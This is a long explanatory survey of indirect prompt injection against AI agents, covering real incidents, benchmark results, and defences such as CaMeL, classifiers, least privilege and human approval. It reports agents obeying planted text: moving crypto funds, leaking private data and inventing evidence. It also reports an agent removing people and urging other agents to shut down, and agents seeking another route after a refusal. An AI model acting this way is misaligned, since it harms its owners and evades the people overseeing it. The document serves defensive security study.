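Google scanned the same archive and mostly found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were unsophisticated. The number of injections Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown.

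Other reports come from security vendors, which have a commercial reason to stress the threat. Forcepoint described live injections in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In July 2026, Zscaler disclosed two campaigns it had found, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). One tried to get coding agents to pay for a fake software licence, and the other promoted a fake version of a cryptocurrency service.

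Zscaler tested both sites by running its own agent with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake cryptocurrency site as legitimate, but not when they had the real site for comparison. These were sandbox tests, and Mascellino mentions no victims who lost money.

### An attack that moved money

In May 2026, an attacker obtained cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 through a message on the social network X. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes how the message led two AI systems, xAI's chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet. The OECD's description is an AI-written summary, but the human-edited AI Incident Database (2026) also lists the case.

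A developer of Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, said that 80% of the funds had been returned, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. That would leave about $30,000 to $40,000 unrecovered.

The developer also said that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that uses it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Bankrbot therefore apparently treated a post from Grok's account as authorisation to pay. If so, the attacker only had to influence what Grok wrote.

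### One hostile agent in a team

Agents increasingly divide work among themselves, and an agent may trust a message from another agent more than a web page. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) tests what happens when one agent in a team is hostile. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has 188 harmful actions in four simulated settings. In the travel-planning setting, separate agents make plans, recommend hotels, buy tickets and send messages.

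The adversary controlled one agent completely and tried to get another to carry out a particular harmful action, such as an unauthorised purchase. The researchers gave each agent in a team a turn as the adversary, except when it was the one meant to carry out the action. They counted a success when certain keywords appeared in the target's tool calls or messages. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent:

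| Model | Travel planning | Financial articles | Programming | Debate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.7 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 34.4 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6 | 32.9 | 16.7 | 38.9 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 46.6 | 28.2 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 27.0 | 9.9* | 32.4 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| Command R | 23.7 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 38.1 | 28.6 |
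| Qwen3-32B | 64.6 | 18.7* | 12.3* | 3.0 | 24.6 |

\* The agents could not perform their roles or use their tools properly.

Qwen3 has the lowest overall rate, but partly because its agents couldn't do the work in two settings. In travel planning it was the most vulnerable model. Nöther and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family. However, the hostile agent always ran on the same model as its targets, so a team with a larger model also faced a more capable adversary. The results can't separate the effect of the larger targets from that of the stronger adversary.

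A general warning in each agent's system prompt had little effect. The paper's text reports that it slightly lowered the attack success rate for both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1, but the detailed results show a slight rise for GPT-4.1. A more effective defence was to add an agent that read the team's messages and stopped the task if it found hostile behaviour. This cut the attack success rate by 55% on Llama 3.1 70B and by 24% on GPT-4.1, and raised a false alarm about 5% of the time.

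### Messages that spread

In BAD-ACTS, the adversary controls a team member from the start. An outsider can also attack by sending a single message that honest agents then spread. Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and could post in a forum, message one another and trade.

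In one test, the researchers sent a malicious message to one agent in a group of six. All six agents received it, disclosed private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes and triggered over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

False claims spread in a similar way. An attacker got one agent to post an accusation against another and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. In another test, the attacker controlled three accounts that vouched for one another's story. Agents that tried to verify the story with these accounts believed they had confirmed it, and many then disclosed private information. Microsoft doesn't say how many agents complied or refused, so these tests, like the cases in *Agents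 of Chaos*, show that such attacks can work but not how often.

An agent named Ash had stored a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. After the outsider added harmful rules, Ash removed people from its server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent by sending it the link, without being asked.

Caution can also spread between agents. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

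### Unusual arguments in negotiation

An agent can also harm its owner by making a bad deal, without following any hidden instruction. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, tested this in a simulated market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 benefits both sides. At $5, for example, the buyer can afford six beans and the seller gains $6. If the seller accepts $3 a bean for all ten, it gets $30 for beans it values at $40.

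The researchers used a language model to generate about 30,000 negotiating strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to trade. The strategies were often absurd, such as inventing rules or emergencies that supposedly capped the price. A buyer running on GPT-5 then used them against three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash took a loss in 0.2% of its negotiations as seller, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 17.1%.

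For comparison, GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without any of these strategies, and neither side ever took a loss. A 0.5% loss rate would produce about five losses on average in that many rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison for the other two sellers, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may be due to poor bargaining rather than the strategies.

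Huang and colleagues suggest that strange arguments work because safety training focuses on tactics that fool people. They say the models resisted familiar tactics, such as appeals to authority, but give no loss rates for those, so it is unclear how much the strangeness added to the effect. They also cite a live case, reported by The Wall Street Journal, in which journalists got an AI-run vending machine to give away snacks by inventing business reasons and showing it forged documents.

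The small model did worst here, whereas in BAD-ACTS the larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason is that every seller faced the same GPT-5 buyer, while in BAD-ACTS more capable targets faced a more capable adversary.

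## Training and filtering as defences

A developer can try to keep an agent from accepting hostile text by training the model to treat what it reads differently or by filtering the text around the model. Both methods make errors less likely, but how much less depends on who is attacking and how often.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others. They use conversations in which two sources conflict, such as a system prompt that limits a shopping agent to orders under $50 and a web page with instructions to spend more. They then reward replies that follow the higher-ranking source. This training doesn't change the text the model reads in later use, but it gives the role labels more influence on what the model does.

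This defence works best when a hostile instruction is clearly labelled and openly contradicts a higher one. Some planted text contradicts no higher instruction, such as the scammer's account number in the AgentDojo bill. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, though the two tests may differ in difficulty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

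A ranking also depends on the model identifying where a text came from. StruQ, a defence from 2024, trains a model to treat one part of its input as instructions and another as data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated it in every case they tried in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), mostly because the model accepted text in the data part as if it came from the system.

### Marking untrusted text

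Marking changes the input without changing the model. In Spotlighting, software adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and an instruction tells the model how to treat each. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last in the input. Both methods need few resources and no training.

Both also assume that a successful injection distracts the model from the user's task. If an injection looks like a necessary part of that task, emphasising the task doesn't make the injection look less relevant, which may be why repeating the request did little against task injection in AgentLAB.

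### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers collect or generate attacks and train the model to continue the user's task despite them. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to produce realistic injections designed to obtain sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of these scenarios to ignore the planted instructions. It says this significantly lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks.

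SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario from Google's research, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The lower rate is still a serious problem, and training against such attacks may not explain the whole drop, because the two models also differ in other ways.

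A model trained this way may learn to resist the attacks it was shown and few others. Nasr and colleagues compare this problem to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures failed as soon as attackers made new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the model as the model improved, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

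### Classifiers

A classifier, the kind of small screening model used in the STING and AgentLAB tests, can check a web page before it reaches the agent. It can also check the agent's replies and proposed tool calls, and block them. Anthropic uses both kinds of check in some products. Its "probes" inspect tool results for injected instructions, and a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

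The developer has to decide how suspicious a text must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile, and the classifier blocks 90% of hostile pages and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 pages, it blocks 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve of the pages it blocks are harmless. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but block more legitimate text.

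Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections look like ordinary office text when read in isolation, so a classifier can't block them without also blocking a lot of harmless office text.

The quality of the filter matters a great deal. Anthropic tested four of its 2025 models as browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The older safeguards barely helped Opus, but with the improved ones the two models had nearly the same rate.

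### Reasoning before acting

A model that reasons before it acts may notice that an instruction came from a web page and has nothing to do with the user's request. But the planted text is still in its context while it reasons, and can lead it to reason from false premises.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) compares two models with reasoning on and off. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks and had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, in per cent, without the probes:

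| Test | Opus 5, reasoning | Opus 5, none | Sonnet 5, reasoning | Sonnet 5, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 2.68 | 3.61 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93 | 84.94 | 19.47 | 40.30 |
| Operating a screen | 0.18 | 3.57 | 2.25 | 4.86 |

Reasoning helped in four of the six comparisons. One exception, Sonnet 5 against the original attacker, rests on about 24 successful attacks versus 12 in 8,000 attempts. In the coding tests, another filter redirected many of Opus 5's requests to an older model, so those results partly measure the older model. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, so earlier comparisons of this kind are unreliable for the Claude 5 models.

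### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against attacks designed around each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to beat it and ran it with plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

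| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeated request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
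| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret phrase and treats the incoming text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the tool results must have prompted them.

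Static tests had given a very different impression. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Designers could have seen the attacks in a static test in advance, and many had used such attacks to build their defences. A static test can therefore reveal a weak defence, but a good score may only reflect familiarity with the attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that even an adaptive test can't prove a defence secure. In the scenarios where they compared their automated search with human participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans, taken together, succeeded every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

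Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, and the tests differed in difficulty, so the table can't show which defence is best. It also doesn't measure the resources the attacks required. The researchers assumed an attacker with large resources and, for the classifiers, gave the attacker the classifier's score after each attempt, which a real attacker would rarely have.

Jailbreak tests of newer models show the same contrast. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful aims. It counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks.

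### The laboratories' latest figures

Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* in the Fable 5.1 system card as a reason not to rely on static benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for the model's November successor, which also has a section on prompt injection. These are the results for Fable 5.1, all with reasoning on:

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios breached, without → with |
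|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Adaptive | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Adaptive, stronger | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | Adaptive | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Attacks first developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

The safeguards were the probes in the first three tests and auto mode in the last. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they saved only two of 38 scenarios, and an attacker with 200 attempts could still usually get through.

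The stronger attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 scenarios on which Anthropic then reported results. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the original attacker on the same scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Still, anyone who had seen only the 2.68% figure would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

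Fable 5.1's filter for cybersecurity misuse seems to have made other attacks more likely to succeed, because it passes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of the coding requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attempts.

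The browsing result needs a similar qualification, because testers had developed those attacks on Opus 4.7 and hadn't designed them to defeat Fable 5.1 or auto mode. No successes in 1,100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27% at the usual 95% confidence level, or higher if attempts on the same scenario tend to fail together. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in an earlier test of 129 browser scenarios. In the September tests, the attacks succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios when Opus 5 had no added safeguards, and in none with auto mode.

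### Why the figures can't be ranked

OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's 9.26% or 0.07% for Fable 5.1 do not show which company's model is safer. Anthropic's own figures for a single model range from 0.07% to 56.87%, depending on the attacker and the type of task. A comparison would need the same attacks, number of attempts, tasks and safeguards.

The laboratories also define a successful attack differently. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an attack succeeds only if the planted text extracts sensitive information from conversations the attacker hasn't seen, and does so across many different conversations. This is harder than getting an agent to take one known action in one known scenario, so a low success rate on Google's test could hide a weakness that an easier test would reveal.

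The nearest thing to a common test is Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays 1,804 attacks from its competitions. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. For most other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The test conditions weren't identical. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with misuse filters on but without special protection against injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own protections. Gray Swan also chose attacks that worked on many models, and all the attacks were fixed before testing.

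Results on this benchmark also change with its contents. When Opus 5 came out, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. The 4.8% in September came after the reported results had expanded by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a rate of 33.6% after ten attempts for Opus 4.5 on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Progress alone can't be assumed to explain the drop from that figure to the later ones, because the attacks were different.

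### The value of a higher cost

Defences may still be useful even if a determined attacker can defeat nearly all of them. SecurityWeek makes the usual argument that the realistic aim of cybersecurity is to make attacks harder and more costly. Google similarly argues that its layers of protection force adversaries into methods that are easier to spot or need more resources. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider classifiers a useful but limited component because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

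Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This is a good argument when an attacker has to experiment on a live service that monitors for such attempts. It is weaker when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same product, or when someone else has already found a working attack. The effort of finding an attack also matters less when the attack can reach many victims. As Anthropic notes, one email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that summarises them.

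Even a low rate leaves many failures at scale. At a success rate of 0.5%, 100,000 encounters with hostile text lead to about 500 failures:

100,000 × 0.005 = 500

If each encounter were independent, the actual number of failures would usually be between about 455 and 545. But real attacks are copied, so a provider might see almost no failures for months and then thousands within a day, once someone finds a message that works. The harm depends on what each failure allows, so 500 stolen passwords are much more serious than 500 misleading summaries.

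Combining defences can reduce the rate of successful injections, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Suppose a filter misses 10% of injections and the model, without a filter, obeys 5%. If these failures were independent, 0.5% of injections would succeed. If the filter missed every injection that fools the model, the rate would stay at 5%.

Anthropic's results with the stronger coding attacker suggest that such overlap can be considerable:

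| Model, with reasoning | No probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

The probes stopped four fifths of the attacks that fooled Opus 5, but only a fifth of those that fooled Sonnet 5. One explanation is that Sonnet already resisted the more obvious attacks, so those that remained were also hard for the probes to detect. If an attacker designed attacks to defeat both the model and the probes, the probes would stop an even smaller share of the attacks that fool the model. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks to defeat several classifiers at once, and the attacks succeeded.

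### Defences in long contexts

These tests give little idea of how well the defences would work late in a long task. Neither the main experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second* nor Anthropic's injection tests for Fable 5.1 vary the length of the context. Google's method uses many different conversation histories to test whether an attack works in unfamiliar conversations, but it doesn't test whether resistance falls after 100,000 tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that its separate automated audit of Fable 5.1's general behaviour has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks.

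Context length could affect each defence differently. Training a model to rank instructions might be less reliable in long contexts if most of the training examples were short. The uneven refusal results for long contexts also raise this possibility. A classifier that checks each tool result separately wouldn't be affected by the length of the agent's context, but it could miss an attack spread over several results that each look harmless. Markers might disappear when software compacts the context, leaving a summary in which a stranger's claim looks the same as the user's words.

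## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Training and filtering make hostile text less likely to fool a model, but a persistent attacker can usually still succeed. Other defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. For example, a shopping agent with only $50 to spend can't lose more than $50 of its owner's money to a hostile seller, however persuasive the product page is.

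### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds such restrictions into the way the agent works. Willison (2025) goes through the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document.

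An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first, the planner, sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
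document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The second model, the reader, reads the notes but has no tools. It can only return the value the program needs, such as an email address. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

The interpreter also tags each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so the tags on Bob's address show that it came from the notes. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or blocks the call. The policy for sending email might require the recipient to be a trusted contact. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

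Suppose the notes contain a planted instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The planner never sees it, and the program has no step that forwards anything. If someone has instead changed Bob's address, the program runs as planned but with the wrong recipient. Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern, separated the two models but had no tags, so it would have sent the document to the wrong person. CaMeL's policy can catch this, but if Bob isn't a trusted contact, the user is asked the same question whether the address is real or false.

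### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can't make tool calls outside it. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add a new branch. This holds even if the model that reads a hostile document accepts everything in it as true. CaMeL's policies also restrict what data each tool call can use.

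Neither layer checks whether the data is true. If the notes name the wrong document and Bob is a trusted contact, CaMeL will send it to him. The altered bill in AgentDojo is more serious, because the user has asked the agent to pay whatever account the file names. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) places this outside the scope of any defence that only tracks where data came from. Such a defence could block all payments based on files, but it can't distinguish an honest bill from a false one.

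CaMeL also trusts the user's message, which may contain hostile text copied from elsewhere. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that the system doesn't inspect the final reply, so a summary could pass a planted instruction to its reader. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the software that enforces it works correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking could miss information revealed when the program skipped a step. They built an alternative interpreter and used computer-checked proofs to show that it tracks this information correctly.

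A team of agents can lose CaMeL's protection even if every agent runs it. When one agent includes text from a web page in a request to another, the second agent treats that text as trusted. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. Sending instructions and data separately between agents reduced the rate to zero.

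### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL blocks nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but the agent also completes fewer legitimate tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published result for GPT-4o with their own run of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL alongside two other defences, and Garby and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks:

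| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence |
| All AgentDojo tasks, adapted version | 29.9% | 60.8% with either of the other defences |
| Banking tasks only, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's policies switched off |

In the original CaMeL paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent needs 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it.

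Some tasks fail because the policies forbid them, and others because the planner has to write a complete, working program before it has seen any data. *MetaPermit* (2026) found many failures of the second kind when it ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7. Both the attack and the user's task failed in 5,581 test runs, and in 4,706 of these the agent had made at most two tool calls. Part of CaMeL's low attack success rate in that test therefore came from agents that did very little.

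CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, with no policies set, on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and by about 27 points for the other three models. Real policies would probably lower it further.

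AgentDojo can't show whether CaMeL's guarantee is worth this trade-off, because simpler defences also do well against the benchmark's fixed attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. No attack succeeded, and GPT-4o still completed 74.1% of tasks. They took this as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. In the team version, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection against new attacks doesn't depend on a model detecting them.

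### Design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from controlling an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains possible |
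|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The model may pick the wrong action, and it can't use what an action finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Planted text can change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get a false answer about itself |
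| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads, and the planner handles the reader's results without seeing them | The reader can return a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program can process false data |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into an action | The message can still affect that first action |

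Map-reduce would suit the recruiter's agent that scores job applications. If a separate model read each CV and could return only a number, a hidden sentence could raise that applicant's score and might get him an interview he didn't deserve, but it couldn't book the interview directly or lower anyone else's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such limits on agents because they think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

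### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that developers can apply without rebuilding the agent. Within a single session, an agent should do no more than two of the following without supervision:

- process untrusted input;
- access private data or sensitive systems;
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant might read messages from strangers, search the user's inbox and send replies. Its developer could restrict one of these abilities by limiting the assistant to messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or requiring a person to approve each message to a new recipient. If a task needs all three abilities and can't continue in a new session, Meta says the agent needs human approval or another reliable check.

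The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of an injection, such as the theft of private data, but an agent that follows it can still give its user false information from a web page. The rule also treats each property as present or absent, whereas CaMeL can allow one email and block another depending on where the recipient's address came from. Meta reports no measurements of how well the rule works.

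### Least privilege

Least privilege is the older security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo by running an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can block individual function calls. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it could call only the functions its task needed. The model saw the same list of functions both times, so the difference came from the kernel blocking calls, not from the model's judgement.

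This result depends on someone knowing in advance which functions a task needs. AgentDojo's tool filter has a model choose them for each task, and the model can choose badly. *NOMOS* (2026) tested the filter on one set of tasks and found that it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8% but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 79.2% to 58.3%. A system that checked each call against a written policy reduced completion by only 8.3 percentage points, and no attack reached its goal.

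Narrow permissions don't help if the attack uses a function that the task requires. A shopping agent has to be able to place orders, which is what a hostile seller wants it to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user had asked. After a refusal, agents also tended to look for another way to reach the same result.

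### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

Most of these designs rely on a person to decide when the software can't, which works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they are approving.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. A test that included dangerous commands is better evidence. Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, according to the software blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't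 decline during a session.

Even the early rate was low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Many approval prompts also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't made the effect of the command clear. For example, a request to run a script may look routine without showing what the script does.

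Asking people to write rules in advance may not work better than asking them to review each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people who reviewed actions one at a time approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Among the first 94 participants, policies written by participants blocked 25 percentage points fewer of these actions than individual review did, though only 16 of the 94 were in the policy group. This is a concern for CaMeL if it relies on ordinary users to set its policies.

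Approving a whole plan requires fewer decisions than approving each action. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Another option is to interrupt the user only for risky actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) found no production system that did this. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August, comes close. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. But a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands offers no guarantee, and an attacker can search for the ones it misses.

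A sandbox also reduces the need for approvals, by confining the agent to a restricted part of a computer. Anthropic calls this approach safe but laborious, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

### Keeping untrusted text out of later steps

An agent on a long task may reread hostile text at every step or save it for a later session. Several defences try to remove the text or restrict where it can go.

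*AgentSys*, by Wen and colleagues, gives each tool result to a short-lived worker agent. The main agent specifies what information it needs and in what format. The worker reads the raw result and returns only that information, and software rejects any answer in the wrong format. If the worker needs more tools, a separate check must approve them, and another worker handles the new result. The main agent's context therefore stays short and contains no raw tool output. As with CaMeL, the format check can confirm that an answer is a date or a price, but not that it is correct.

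Starting each task with a fresh context also removes old text, and Meta's rule treats a new session as a clean start. But an agent can lose useful information. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash caught an impostor, then lost that information when the impostor moved to a new channel. A fresh context could also remove the history of ordinary tasks that made seven open-weight models safer in tests by Sun, Liu and Weng.

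A fresh context offers no protection if the agent then loads a poisoned memory. Tagging each memory entry with its source could help. The agent might then be allowed to use an entry from a stranger's email in a summary, but not to choose who receives a payment. Anything the agent derived from the entry would have to carry the same tag, because agents often copy hostile text into their records of what they have done. CaMeL's interpreter already passes tags on to derived data within a task. For coding agents, Meta suggests the simpler measure of filtering everything that enters the context by who wrote it and having people review the mistakes. Neither the CaMeL evaluations above nor Meta's article measures how well such records of source protect memory across sessions.

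### Shadow memory

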